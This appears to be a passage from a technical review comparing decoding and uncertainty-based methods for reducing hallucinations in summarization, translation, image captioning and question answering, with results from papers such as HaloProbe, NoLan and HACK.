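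On summaries of BBC articles, a single model scored 23.6 for faithfulness on FactCC, a program that checks whether an article supports its summary. Four separately trained models together scored 27.4 or 32.9, depending on how the decoder combined them. Word overlap with the reference summaries hardly changed. However, a single model trained with a more conventional algorithm scored 27.5, so only the combination that scored 32.9 was a clear improvement.

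Separate training runs were most useful for translation models trained from scratch. With beam search, using four models from separate runs raised BLEU on a German–English test from 35.9 to 38.3, while using four variants from a single run did not improve it. The gains were larger when the models' outputs differed more. The disagreement that uncertainty-aware beam search penalises is therefore useful here, because it gives the decoder a wider range of candidates.

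Dale and colleagues similarly retranslated suspicious sentences and found that beam search with dropout switched on produced better candidates than the other generation methods they tried. The results kept improving beyond ten candidates. They then used a separate score to choose among the finished translations.

Other methods keep beam search but change its scoring. *Confidence-Aware Sub-Structure Beam Search (CABS)* (2024) generates structured data and scores each complete sub-structure instead of each token. Under one of its two confidence measures, at a threshold where 90% of accepted values were correct, CABS recovered 58.6% of the correct values, compared with 34.8% for ordinary beam search. *Improved Beam Search for Hallucination Mitigation in Abstractive Summarization* (2022) ranks candidate summaries with a model trained to recognise entailment, so the score depends directly on the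 source.

*HaloProbe* (Zohrabi, Hasani et al., 2026) comes closest to fixing the weaknesses of the uncertainty penalty in captioning. A trained detector estimates whether each object in a caption is real, using the captioning model's attention and confidence, the object's position, and how often the caption repeats it. The decoder generates five continuations of 20 tokens, keeps the one with the best score and repeats the process. The score penalises objects that the detector classifies as hallucinated and gives a smaller reward for those it classifies as real.

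The detector judges the object that the model has named, so it can prefer a continuation with "bicycle" to one with "motorcycle". The reward also means that a caption gains nothing by leaving out objects the detector accepts. Zohrabi and colleagues measured both hallucination and F1, which combines the accuracy of the objects mentioned with the share of real objects covered:

| Model | CHAIRi, ordinary beam search | CHAIRi, HaloProbe | F1, ordinary beam search | F1, HaloProbe |
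|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 15.6% | 7.2% | 74.6 | 76.1 |
| Qwen3-VL | 7.9% | 4.9% | 74.9 | 75.2 |
| InternVL3.5 | 9.5% | 5.2% | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Hallucination falls by 38% to 54%, and F1 rises slightly for all three models. The decoder still has to generate five continuations, so its computation grows with the beam width, but it needs only one vision-language model. The detector learned from CHAIR's labels on MSCOCO photographs, and Zohrabi and colleagues tested it with the same metric on photographs from the same collection. It may therefore have learned to avoid some correct objects that CHAIR wrongly flags. A developer would also need new labels to train it for tables or translation.

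## Other ways to use uncertainty while generating

Uncertainty-aware beam search can avoid an uncertain position but cannot choose a better word there. The methods below compare candidate words, or finished outputs that may differ by only one word.

### Discounting words that are likely anyway

Van der Poel, Cotterell and Meister (2022), in *Mutual Information Alleviates Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, suggest that a summarizer that is unsure how to continue falls back on words that were frequent in its training data. They tested the link with uncertainty on the 500 BBC summaries in which annotators had marked unsupported content for Maynez and colleagues. They ran two summarizers over these texts, one trained from scratch on BBC articles and one built on BART, a model with extensive earlier training. The average entropy of the predictions, in nats, was:

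| Token in the summary | Trained from scratch | BART |
|---|---|---|
| Supported by the article | 3.69 | 2.39 |
| First in a hallucinated passage | 4.20 | 3.12 |
| Later in a hallucinated passage | 3.74 | 2.45 |

Entropy is higher at the start of a hallucinated passage and almost back to normal for the rest of it, as Snel and Oh later found too. But journalists wrote these summaries, so the figures show that the models were less certain when predicting outside information a journalist had added. This is weaker evidence than high entropy at hallucinations the models generated themselves.

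Their decoder uses entropy as a switch. It scores each possible next token $y$ as

$$\text{score}(y) = \ln p(y \mid c_i) - \lambda \, \mathbb{1}[H(y_i \mid c_i) \ge \tau] \, \ln p_{\text{LM}}(y \mid y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})$$

The term in square brackets is 1 when the entropy reaches a threshold $\tau$ and 0 otherwise, so decoding below the threshold is ordinary beam search. The probability $p_{\text{LM}}$ comes from a separate language model that sees the summary so far but not the article. Subtracting its logarithm favours words that the article makes more likely. With $\lambda = 1$, the score is the pointwise mutual information between the word and the article.

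Suppose an article says that a mayor grew up in Hull, and the summary has reached "who grew up in". With invented probabilities and $\lambda = 0.13$, the scores are:

| Next token | Probability with the article | Probability without it | Ordinary score | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "London" | 0.30 | 0.20 | −1.20 | −0.99 |
| "Hull" | 0.25 | 0.005 | −1.39 | −0.70 |

London is a likely word whatever the article is about, so the adjustment raises its score only slightly. Hull is unlikely without the article, so its score rises more and it moves ahead. A penalty on the position would have lowered both scores equally and left London first.

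A large $\lambda$ is risky because a word can be extremely unlikely both with and without the article and still have a high ratio between the two probabilities. At $\lambda = 1$, a token with a probability of 0.0001 with the article and 0.0000001 without it would score higher than Hull. Van der Poel's group chose a weight of 0.13 for the model trained from scratch. Making the adjustment at every position lowered ROUGE-L by 3.1%, compared with 1.0% when it was made only above the threshold.

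The thresholds are not very selective, though. For the model trained from scratch, the threshold is 3.56 nats, which is below the average entropy of supported tokens, so the adjustment must often be active on supported tokens. For BART, it is 3.60 nats, well above the model's average entropy at the start of a hallucination, so the adjustment probably misses many hallucinations.

The results are mixed. For the model trained from scratch, FACTScore, an automatic measure of factuality, rose from 0.155 to 0.167, but FactCC fell from 0.221 to 0.193. For BART, FACTScore rose from 0.126 to 0.128 and FactCC fell from 0.232 to 0.227. Van der Poel and colleagues trust FACTScore more because its classifier was trained on BBC summaries, while FactCC's was trained on other news. That preference is reasonable, but they had no human ratings to test it against.

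Their own example shows the method both helping and failing. The article describes a driver who had been drinking and killed a motorcyclist, an off-duty police support officer. The adjustment correctly changed "a man" to "a drink-driver" in BART's summary, but the other model's summary now described a driver who "crashed into a car which killed a couple". The word "couple" appears in the article where the driver admits to a couple of pints, so a word can be associated with the source and still make the summary false.

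### Checking whether a word comes from the table

In *Sticking to the Facts*, Tian, Narayan and colleagues (2019) studied WikiBio, a dataset for generating the first sentence of a Wikipedia biography from the article's information box. One box gave the birth date and birthplace of Frank Lino, a member of a New York crime family, along with a photo caption mentioning FBI surveillance. A standard model wrote that Lino was "an American criminal defense attorney". Tian and colleagues suspect that such phrases appear when a model writes a content word because it fits the preceding words, without attending to the source.

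Their confidence score for a token combines two quantities:

$$C_i = A_i + (1 - A_i)\, P_B(y_i \mid y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})$$

The network predicts each word from the sum of two vectors, one carrying information from the table and the other carrying information only from the preceding words. The attention score $A_i$, which runs from 0 to 1, measures how much the first vector contributes. $P_B$ is the probability of the word under a language model meant to learn sentence templates. Tian and colleagues give this model less information about words taken from the table, because it could otherwise learn from one example that anyone called Walter is a pilot.

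In an example with invented values, "born" has an attention score of 0.3 and a template probability of 0.9, which gives a confidence of 0.93. "Brooklyn", copied from the table, has 0.85 and 0.01, for a confidence of 0.85. "Attorney" has 0.3 and 0.05, for a confidence of 0.34. The generator's own probability for "attorney" after "criminal defense" could be close to 1, so this score can in principle flag a word that entropy would miss. The score would fail if the model attended to the FBI caption but generated a wrong word based on it.

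Tian and colleagues use the confidence score mainly in training. In 62% of WikiBio's examples, the reference sentence diverges from the table. Their method therefore samples words from each reference, favouring those with high confidence, and trains the generator only on the sampled words. The generator and the confidence score improve together. During decoding, the method multiplies each token's probability by a power of its confidence. It can also replace low-confidence tokens with a placeholder, which it deletes from the finished sentence.

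Raters judged 500 sentences from each system. Coverage measures how much of the table a sentence includes:

| System | Faithful | Coverage | Fluent | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointer-Generator | 79.6% | 39.4% | 93.6% | 19.1 |
| The same, with confidence | 86.8% | 37.8% | 94.6% | 17.0 |
| BERT-to-LSTM | 75.6% | 38.4% | 95.2% | 20.1 |
| With confidence, placeholder below 0.5 | 79.4% | 38.7% | 97.0% | 19.3 |
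| With confidence, placeholder below 0.8 | 84.8% | 38.7% | 89.6% | 18.7 |

The first system's gain of 7.2 points is statistically significant, unlike the gain from uncertainty-aware beam search on ToTTo. Part of the gain comes from writing less. For example, the sentence about Lino now ends "is an American", which is faithful but gives almost no information. With the lower placeholder threshold, the second system gained 3.8 points without losing coverage or fluency. The higher threshold produced a larger gain but reduced fluency somewhat.

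It is less clear how much the attention-based confidence score itself contributes. Tian and colleagues replaced it with the generator's ordinary token probability and kept everything else the same. PARENT precision, which checks the output against both the table and the reference, was 77.6 for the standard model, 78.8 with ordinary probability and 79.5 with the full method. So more than half of the gain on this metric remained without the confidence score.

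### Rejecting captions with a doubtful object

Petryk, Darrell and colleagues (2023), in *Simple Token-Level Confidence Improves Caption Correctness*, leave beam search unchanged and check its finished captions. Their captioner, OFA, produces 25 candidates per photograph. Starting with the most probable caption, a program finds each word that names one of MSCOCO's 80 object types and looks up OFA's confidence in that word. If the confidence for any of these words is below a threshold, the program rejects the caption and tries the next one. If all 25 fail, it returns the most probable caption, though Petryk and colleagues note that a system could decline to give a caption instead.

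The simpler version uses the word's own probability as its confidence. The other trains a small network to predict whether the captioner's next token will match a human caption. The network's inputs are the image features and the whole caption, including the words after the one being scored, which were not available to the captioner when it generated that word. For both versions, Petryk and colleagues set the confidence threshold so that at least 99% of the accepted objects in a validation set were actually in the images.

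The learned version needs extra captioned photographs, so they also tried using those photographs to train the captioner further. The table gives CHAIRi in percent:

| Captioner | Original | More training data | Word probability | Learned confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OFA-Large | 1.78 | 1.38 | 1.24 | 1.17 |
| OFA-Base | 2.39 | 1.89 | 1.75 | 1.48 |
| OFA-Tiny | 7.23 | 6.83 | 6.86 | 6.43 |

For OFA-Large, word probability reduces hallucination nearly 90% as much as the learned network does, but it helps the smallest captioner much less. Learned confidence lowered the share of OFA-Large captions with any hallucinated object from 2.79% to 1.74%, and CIDEr dropped slightly, from 144.4 to 141.8. More training data reduced hallucination less but raised CIDEr to 153.3.

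Most of the rejections are false alarms. The learned version replaced the first-choice caption for 5,401 of 20,252 photographs, and only 6.8% of those captions contained a hallucinated object. It still caught about 370 of the roughly 565 hallucinated captions in the test set. False alarms do little damage because the replacement is another probable caption of the same photograph. The replacements also used a slightly larger vocabulary, so the method, unlike a heavy uncertainty penalty, doesn't push the captioner towards stock sentences.

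Some replacements are more general words, such as "vehicle" for "car" or "fruit" for "apples". A general word is less likely to be wrong, but CHAIR may not check it, so the drop in CHAIR scores could overstate the improvement. The learned network, trained on human captions, also rejects some captions for mentioning a table that is in the photograph but missing from the annotations.

### Choosing the output that others resemble

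Minimum Bayes risk decoding, which Daheim and colleagues adapted to use several models, doesn't need a list of words to check. In symbols, it returns

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y' \in \mathcal{H}} \sum_{y \in \mathcal{H}} u(y, y')$$

where $\mathcal{H}$ contains the candidates from all the models and $u$ measures how similar two texts are. The sum estimates how useful an output would be on average if any of the others might be the right one.

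Suppose four models each summarize the article about the mayor. Two name Hull, one London and one Leeds, and the sentences are otherwise identical. If the similarity is 1 for identical sentences and 0.9 for those that differ in the city, each Hull summary scores 3.8 and the other two score 3.7, so Hull wins by only 0.1. If the Hull summaries were also worded unusually, one of the others could easily score higher, because the similarity measure gives no special weight to the city.

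With ten candidates from each of four models, this takes 1,600 comparisons. Comparing candidates only within each model's set takes 400. Daheim and colleagues measure hallucination in translation by the average LaBSE similarity between source and output. For a fine-tuned language model, this average rose from 83.5 to 84.2 with four separately trained models, and to 84.0 with four variants sampled from one training run, which required no extra training. These gains are small, and it is hard to tell from an average over all sentences how many severe hallucinations disappeared.

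The method also works on models whose providers don't reveal probabilities, since it needs only their text. Pooling the translations of three prompted language models raised BLEU from 24.6, the average for single models, to 29.1. Some of the gain may therefore come from adding models that were better than average.

When all the candidates score poorly, the system can abstain and pass the sentence to a person. This method resembles semantic entropy, but it uses graded similarity instead of sorting outputs by meaning. On German-English translation, the average similarity among all the candidates was a slightly better guide to when to abstain than the winning candidate's score. Average similarity worked with random sampling, even from a single model. It failed completely with beam search from a single model, probably because beam search returns near-copies, which are similar whether or not they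 are right. It worked again with more varied ensembles.

### Comparing predictions with and without the image

All the models in an ensemble may have learned to assume that a vase stands on a table. Contrastive decoding aims to detect this kind of error by changing the input instead of the model. Leng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) introduced a version for images in *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding*. When they added noise to a picture of a black banana, the model's probability for "black" fell and those for "yellow" and "green" rose. The model's predictions from a noisy image therefore show what it tends to assume.

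At each step their method runs the model twice, once on the original image and once on the noisy one, and favours words that the clear image makes more likely. Ren, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *NoLan*, leave the image out of the second run altogether. In terms of probabilities, their rule is

$$p_{\text{new}}(y) \propto p(y \mid \text{image}) \left( \frac{p(y \mid \text{image})}{p(y \mid \text{no image})} \right)^{\alpha}$$

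where both predictions also depend on the prompt and the words so far. This is close to van der Poel's adjustment, but with the same model supplying both probabilities and no entropy threshold.

Ren and colleagues give the example of a picture of Snow White with six dwarfs. The model's answer is seven, with or without the picture. Suppose that with the picture it gives "seven" a probability of 0.6 and "six" 0.4, and without it 0.9 and 0.05. At $\alpha = 1$, "seven" gets a weight of 0.6 × 0.6/0.9 = 0.4 and "six" gets 0.4 × 0.4/0.05 = 3.2, so the answer changes to six. The method only amplifies the effect the picture already has on the probabilities. If the picture had not changed them, the ratio of the two probabilities would be 1 for every word and the rule would have no effect.

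A very confident error can also survive because the correct word is discarded before the comparison. Dividing by tiny probabilities can promote absurd words, so Leng and colleagues first discard every token with less than a tenth of the top token's probability. If "seven" has a probability of 0.97, "six" has at most 0.03 and is discarded. *Self-Aug* (2025) makes this cut-off depend on entropy, so it is stricter when the model is confident and looser when it is unsure. That protects correct words in uncertain predictions, but it makes confident errors even harder to change.

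#### How strong to make the contrast

Ren's group compared the two predictions on questions about whether an object was in a photograph. The KL divergence between them averaged 1.20 for correct answers and 0.46 for wrong ones, so the image had less influence when the model was wrong. One version of NoLan therefore increases $\alpha$ when the predictions are similar:

$$\alpha = 0.8 \left( \tanh \frac{1}{\gamma} + 1 \right)$$

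Here $\gamma$ is the average of the KL divergences in the two directions. With the reported averages, $\alpha$ is 1.45 for correct answers and 1.59 for wrong ones. The difference is so small that the adaptive version behaves much like one with a fixed weight, which may be why it does only slightly better.

Ren and colleagues also argue that the language side of the model causes most of these errors, because the image encoder alone was right on 83% of the questions the model got wrong. But the encoder's precision and recall imply that the object was present in about 82% of those questions, so always answering "yes" would have been right almost as often. Most of the errors were therefore failures to recognise a real object, which makes them weak evidence about why models invent objects.

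#### A retest with greedy decoding

These questions come from POPE, a test that asks whether a named object is present. It chooses the absent objects at random, from common objects, or from objects that often accompany those in the photograph ("adversarial"). Leng and Ren compared their methods with random sampling. Alvi, Shuvo and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Gated Dynamic Rectification for Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, repeated the comparison for visual contrastive decoding with greedy search. The accuracy of LLaVA-1.5 on MSCOCO photographs, in percent, was:

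| Method | Random | Common | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 83.3 | 81.9 | 79.0 |
| Sampling with visual contrastive decoding | 87.7 | 85.4 | 80.9 |
| Sampling with NoLan, fixed weight | 86.7 | 85.6 | 83.2 |
| Sampling with NoLan, adaptive weight | 87.1 | 85.8 | 83.8 |
| Greedy search (retest) | 87.8 | 86.0 | 83.3 |
| Greedy search with visual contrastive decoding (retest) | 87.0 | 84.3 | 81.3 |

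The retest used a different selection of questions, so small differences between its rows and the others mean little. Even so, plain greedy search does about as well as the best contrastive results, and adding the contrast makes greedy search worse. Much of the original improvement may have come from avoiding the improbable tokens that sampling sometimes picks.

In long captions, visual contrastive decoding raised CHAIRi from 15.3% to 15.9% under greedy search. M3ID, an earlier method that compares predictions with and without the image, lowered it to 14.0%. So removing the image may work better than blurring it, but Alvi and colleagues did not test NoLan.

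Their own method returns to entropy as a trigger. They average the difference between the model's internal states with and without an image, and store the result as a direction. While the model writes, the method adds this direction whenever the current state seems poorly grounded in the image. High entropy at the previous token lowers the threshold for adding it.

CHAIRi fell from 15.3% to 13.6%, and the share of captions with a hallucinated object fell from 53% to 29%, though the captions were also 9% shorter. Most of the improvement comes from the correction rather than its timing. A fixed threshold that triggered the correction equally often reached 14.0% and 30.5%, so entropy accounts for 0.4 and 1.5 points of the reductions. Alvi and colleagues give no confidence intervals and say they have yet to establish whether this margin is stable.

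### What each method needs and what it can reach

| Method | Models and training | Extra computation | Hallucinations it can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy switch (van der Poel and colleagues) | A language model trained on similar text | One pass of that model per token | Generic words chosen at high entropy |
| Attention-based confidence (Tian and colleagues) | A redesigned and retrained generator | Little | Content words written without attending to the source, even probable ones |
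| Caption rejection (Petryk and colleagues) | Labelled objects to set a threshold, and optionally a trained network | A wide beam and a check of its captions | Low-confidence objects, if the beam holds a better caption |
| Minimum Bayes risk (Daheim and colleagues) | Several models, or variants of one | Many outputs and pairwise comparisons | Details on which the outputs disagree |
| Image contrast (Leng and colleagues; Ren and colleagues) | No training | A second pass per token | Words that the text favours and the image counts against |
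| Entropy-timed correction (Alvi and colleagues) | Calibration on labelled images | About 2% more time per token | Objects named when the internal state is weakly tied to the image |

A developer who can only send prompts to a commercial model can use minimum Bayes risk decoding, but the other methods need token probabilities or the model's internal states. The two image methods also depend on the source being easy to remove. A captioning model still produces a sensible sentence without its photograph, but a translation model without its source sentence has nothing to translate and predicts text like an ordinary language model.

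Methods that compare several outputs and methods that alter the input can also find different errors. *Visual Semantic Entropy* (2026) grouped wrong answers about images by how certain the model's visual representation was. Sampled answers had high semantic entropy only where the representation was uncertain. Where it was certain, the samples agreed on the wrong answer, but slightly altering the image made the answers diverge. Minimum Bayes risk decoding with one model would select such a wrong answer, since all the candidates agree on it. Altering the image reveals the error but doesn't provide the right answer, so a system would still have to abstain or process the image again.

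## Fluent errors made with confidence

A confident error is a hallucination that the model generates with high probability and low entropy. A possible example appears in a paper by Maynez and colleagues, where a summarizer was given an article about Zac Goldsmith's campaign to become mayor of London and wrote that "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith" had won. The article mentions supporters of UKIP, a British political party, but nobody called Nigel. The party's leader at the time was Nigel Farage, so the training articles probably contained "UKIP leader Nigel" many times. Maynez and colleagues did not record the model's probabilities, but the model may well have given "Nigel" a very high probability after "UKIP leader".

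Any system can make errors of this kind. Whether a measure of uncertainty would reveal them depends on the cause:

| Cause | Entropy of one model | Deep ensemble | Repeated sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language habits override the source | No | Rarely, because the members learn the same habits | No |
| Memorised training text | Perhaps at the first word, rarely after it | Only if the members learn from different data | Rarely, unless the source changes slightly |
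| Unsupported facts in the training references | Yes if the facts vary, no if they follow a pattern | Rarely, with enough data | Yes if the facts vary, no if they follow a pattern |
| A false answer the model gives consistently | No | Rarely with the same training data, more often with different data | No |

### When the preceding words decide

If a captioning model still produces the same hallucination when a blank image replaces the photograph, the hallucination comes from word patterns the model has learned. Sampling the caption again doesn't help, because each sample comes from the same near-certain prediction.

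Systems that answer from documents have a similar problem. A language model learns many facts in training, so it can often answer a question without using the passage it receives. An answer that the passage does not support is a hallucination, even if the answer is true.

Ansari and Agrahari (2026), in *When Does Uncertainty Measure RAG Hallucination Risk?*, tested how this affects perplexity, a form of sequence log-probability. They used four instruction-tuned models of up to 14 billion parameters and two question sets. In the first test, they prompted each model to make one unsupported change to a short answer, such as a different name or date. Perplexity separated the changed answers from faithful answers of similar length with an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.91.

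This test favours perplexity. The model made the change only because the prompt required it, and Ansari and Agrahari then measured how probable the result was without that instruction. A detail the model would not otherwise have generated is likely to look improbable.

In the second test, the models wrote their own answers from only the top-ranked passage, which often lacked the fact needed to answer the question. For two combinations of model and question set, the AUROC fell to 0.29 and 0.20, so unsupported answers usually had lower uncertainty than supported ones. In some unsupported answers, the model gave a plausible answer from its training. In others, it declined to answer but repeated names from the question that were not in the passage. Refusals are easy to predict, so they explain some of the reversal, though they are not typical hallucinations.

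Adding a second passage raised the AUROC to about 0.75 in both cases. A third combination reached only 0.63 with two passages. The samples are small, with 100 answers each, and one of the single-passage samples had only seven supported answers. But the AUROC clearly rose in both cases, so a developer cannot interpret low perplexity without knowing whether the source contained the answer.

Results on more natural data are weak. On 875 human-labelled answers from RAGTruth, perplexity had an average AUROC of 0.58, although the models were scoring text that other models had written. *INTRYGUE* (2026) scored each response by its highest token entropy and found that the scores of hallucinated and faithful responses overlapped heavily, both on part of RAGTruth and on the BBC summaries.

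### Sentences the model has memorised

A translation model can learn some training sentences almost word for word. Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt (2021), in *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, measured this by training ten German–English models on different random subsets of 160,000 sentence pairs. For each pair, they compared how well models translated it with and without having trained on it. A large gap means that a model translates the sentence well only if it has seen it. One of the most memorised examples was "mjam, mjam, mjam, mjam", translated as "gobble, gobble, gobble, gobble".

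They then took the 100 most memorised sentences and 100 others, and tried inserting each of 30 common words at the start of each source sentence. They counted a hallucination when this changed an acceptable translation almost completely, which happened for 51 of the memorised sentences and one of the others. The difference was smaller with other measures of memorisation. The counts were 42 and 2 with BLEU, and 8 and 4 when only an exact match with the reference counted as memorised.

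A memorised translation can therefore look stable when the model is run again on the same sentence, even though adding one word to the source exposes the problem. Members of an ordinary deep ensemble can all memorise the same pairs because they all train on them. The experiment suggests that training each member on a different subset would make the ensemble more useful, because the models should then disagree about a sentence that only some of them have seen.

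#### Wrong translations in the training data

In a second experiment, Raunak's group added 21,000 mismatched pairs to the training data, about 12% of the total. They arranged the mismatches in four ways and tested each model on 21 sentences:

| Added pairs | BLEU on ordinary test sentences | Result on the 21 sentences |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.7 | No hallucinations |
| Different sources, different wrong translations | 33.8 | 7 hallucinations |
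| 21 wrong translations, each with 1,000 different sources | 33.3 | 9 hallucinations, 8 of them exact copies of a training sentence |
| 21 sources, each with 1,000 different wrong translations | 34.0 | 16 repetitive outputs |
| 21 sources, each with one wrong translation, repeated 1,000 times | 33.9 | The wrong translation, reproduced exactly |

BLEU hardly changed, so a developer who relied on it would not have noticed the damage. One test sentence meant that a situation was unpleasant and should be avoided in future. The model trained on 21 repeated translations rendered it as "the football player said that he had never experienced a victory like this". The model trained on identical repeated pairs wrote "that is what she said".

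Raunak and colleagues did not report probabilities, but the training pairs suggest they would be high. A model trained on a source that always comes with the same wrong translation learns to predict that translation with near certainty. Every ensemble member would learn it too, even from a random subset of the data, because each subset would contain hundreds of copies.

A source with 1,000 different translations should instead produce a very spread-out prediction at the first word, with high entropy. The football sentence is an intermediate case. The model may be unsure whether to begin it, but each later word is easy to predict, so the average entropy over the sentence could be low enough to look safe.

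Copied training text does not always come with high confidence, since sequence log-probability detected fully detached translations better than any other kind of hallucination.

Developers can also spread these errors by training new models on the output of old ones. Raunak and colleagues retranslated the original training sentences with each model and used a program to estimate the number of hallucinations. The estimate was 41 in the human translations, 120 in the output of the model trained without added noise, and 688 in the output of the model trained on the 21 repeated translations. A new model trained on that output would learn from the hallucinations as if they were correct translations.

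### References with facts the source lacks

Summarization has a milder form of the same problem, because the reference summaries suit their articles but include facts the articles don't. Maynez and colleagues point out that summarizers are trained to imitate these references, so a summary can contradict its article and still have a reasonable probability.

Their annotations show outside information in 73.1% of the BBC summaries written by journalists and in 63.3% to 71.5% of those written by the four summarizers. The models misrepresented the article's own content in 16.9% to 19.9% of summaries, compared with 7.4% for journalists. Because the models were trained on the journalists' summaries, imitation could explain the added information but not most of the misrepresentation.

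Such additions have high entropy if they vary in the training data and low entropy if they follow a pattern. For example, if nearly all the training articles about London mayoral elections concern 2016, the model will add "2016" with confidence even to an article about the 2012 election.

Van der Poel's group found that entropy was higher on average where the journalists' additions began, which suggests that many additions are uncertain ones. The confident ones could still be harmful. *Improving Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization with Contrast Candidate Generation and Selection* (2021) reports that a large share of added content consists of names and quantities, and a reader who sees only the summary cannot tell that a plausible year is wrong.

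### Wrong answers that stay the same

*Revisiting Hallucination Detection with Effective Rank-Based Uncertainty* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) notes that a model's uncertainty can be low when its knowledge is systematically wrong or out of date. For example, a model whose training text ends before an election may name the previous office-holder every time.

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) isolated these errors on general-knowledge and science questions. They generated one greedy answer and 15 sampled answers for each question, and called an error self-consistent if all 16 answers were wrong and meant the same thing.

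Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 across four models on errors that varied between samples, but 0.36 to 0.54, roughly the level of guessing, on self-consistent errors. This failure is almost inevitable because self-consistent errors are defined as those on which the samples agree. The more informative result is that the AUROC of token probability also fell, from 0.65–0.86 to 0.46–0.63, so a low-compute score from a single answer does not reliably detect these errors either.

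Tan and colleagues tested models from 1 to 72 billion parameters and found that larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more. If the trend continues, repeated sampling will fail to detect a growing share of the remaining errors.

In *Delusions of Large Language Models*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025) instead counted an error as confident if the model's confidence in it exceeded its average confidence in correct answers. On TriviaQA, 21% to 32% of the errors by five models met this standard when confidence was measured by token probability, 17% to 53% when it was measured by agreement between samples, and 28% to 92% when the models stated their confidence in words. The proportion of confident errors therefore depends partly on how confidence is measured, and a single figure for it means little.

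Scale had mixed effects in this study too. When confidence was measured by agreement between samples, confident errors rose from 32% of all errors in the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 to 42% in the 72-billion-parameter version. As a share of all questions, they fell from 12.8% to 10.4%, because the larger model made fewer errors overall.

Confident errors were also harder to remove. When prompts encouraged the models to decline questions they could not answer, they were less likely to decline questions that had produced confident errors than questions that had produced other errors. When asked to reconsider, they mostly repeated the answer. Xu and colleagues then trained models on artificial data containing false statements and found that confident errors became more common when the false statements were more frequent and more consistent with one another. This result, like the repeated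 wrong translations, suggests that consistent mistakes in training data are one cause of confident errors.

### Errors on questions the model can answer

A model can also be confidently wrong about something it normally gets right. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) looked for such cases by asking questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions without any source text.

They first had to establish that a model knew an answer. They asked the model each question six times, once with greedy decoding and five times with sampling, and kept the question only if all six answers matched the correct one exactly.

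Simhi and colleagues then asked the same questions after one of two short introductions. In one, a child asks for help with a school project. In the other, a student called Bob answers questions in a difficult test that he only needs to pass, and the text contains a few spelling mistakes. They counted the answers that were now wrong as hallucinations, after removing doubtful cases, such as synonyms of the correct answer, which made up between 10% and 45% of the examples.

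They measured certainty in three ways:

- the probability of the first token of the answer
- the gap in probability between the two most likely first tokens
- semantic entropy over sampled answers

For each measure, they chose the threshold that produced the fewest mistakes, counting both certain hallucinations and uncertain correct answers. They set it using equal numbers of hallucinations and correct answers. Hallucinations are few in the natural proportions, so using those would have lowered the threshold and left more hallucinations above it.

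Between 10% and 40% of the hallucinations were still above the threshold. The pattern held for all three measures and for models from the Mistral, Llama and Gemma families. The 27-billion-parameter Gemma model was about as certain of its hallucinations as the 9-billion-parameter version, or slightly more certain.

Instruction tuning made Mistral more confident in its errors. About 20% of the base version's hallucinations had a first-token probability of at least 0.5, while about 20% of the instruction-tuned version's had a probability of at least 0.9. A probability threshold that works for a base model could therefore miss many more errors after tuning.

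Simhi and colleagues also checked whether the certain hallucinations were just noise, in which case the two introductions should produce them on mostly different questions. When certainty was measured by first-token probability, the overlap was 18% to 36%, compared with 3% to 13% for random sets of hallucinations of the same size. So some questions are especially likely to produce a confident mistake. Methods that withhold uncertain answers left many of the certain hallucinations in place.

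One objection is that the model may give Bob's wrong answer a high probability because it fits the story, rather than because the model is confident about the fact. The introduction describes Bob as the weaker student in a test where most people get some answers wrong, so a wrong answer is a reasonable continuation of the text. This objection applies less to the child's request, but that request is also an unusual way to ask a trivia question.

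#### More natural prompts

The later paper *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) addresses much of that objection by adding prompts that only asked for accurate answers and 56 prompts that resembled ordinary requests. Llama named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal when asked directly, but named the Arctic fox when told to be "truthful and meticulously accurate".

Models gave wrong answers to 4% to 14% of the questions they had previously answered correctly six times, depending on the model, questions and prompt. With the realistic prompts, the model was certain in 9% to 43% of those errors. If 5% of known answers go wrong and the model is certain in a fifth of those cases, confident errors affect one known question in a hundred. Confident errors are therefore rare per question, but they make up a large share of the errors that remain after filtering.

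*HACK* sorts hallucinations by whether the model has learned the answer and whether it gives a wrong one with high certainty. Simhi and colleagues shifted the models' internal states in a direction associated with correct answers, which corrected 13% to 21% of errors when the models had learned the answer but only 5% to 7% when they had not. A model that has never learned the answer needs it from an outside source, but a different prompt or a correction during generation may be enough if the model has already learned it.

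Neither study gives a rate for captioning or translation, because both gave the models questions without a source to work from. In captioning, a photograph could correct some of these errors, or the words around an object could create others. Both studies also count any factually wrong answer as a hallucination.

### One token instead of ten answers

Repeated sampling may add less than its cost suggests. Gabriel and Wang (2026), in *The First Token Knows*, compared it with a score taken from the first meaningful token of a single greedy answer. They keep the 100 most probable tokens at that position, rescale their probabilities to sum to 1, and calculate the entropy $H$. First-token confidence is then

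$$\phi_{\text{first}} = 1 - \frac{H}{\ln 100}$$

The score is 1 when one token has all the probability and 0 when all 100 tokens are equally likely. It is still 0.85 when two tokens have a probability of 0.5 each, so a useful threshold may have to be quite high.

On short factual questions, first-token confidence predicted whether three models' answers were correct with an average AUROC of 0.820. Sampling ten more answers and measuring how many agreed in meaning gave 0.793. First-token confidence was reliably better in only three of six comparisons, so Gabriel and Wang describe it as matching the sampling method. First-token confidence needs one answer instead of eleven and no program to compare meanings.

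The two scores were correlated at 0.67 on average, and combining them raised the AUROC by only 0.021. This makes sense for short answers, where the first token often determines the rest. Suppose a model's first-token confidence in a wrong answer is 0.98, and the only other possible token has probability 0.02. At Gabriel and Wang's sampling temperature of 0.7, the wrong token's probability rises to 0.996, and all ten samples begin with it 96% of the time. Sampling then takes ten times as much computation and usually gives the same false reassurance.

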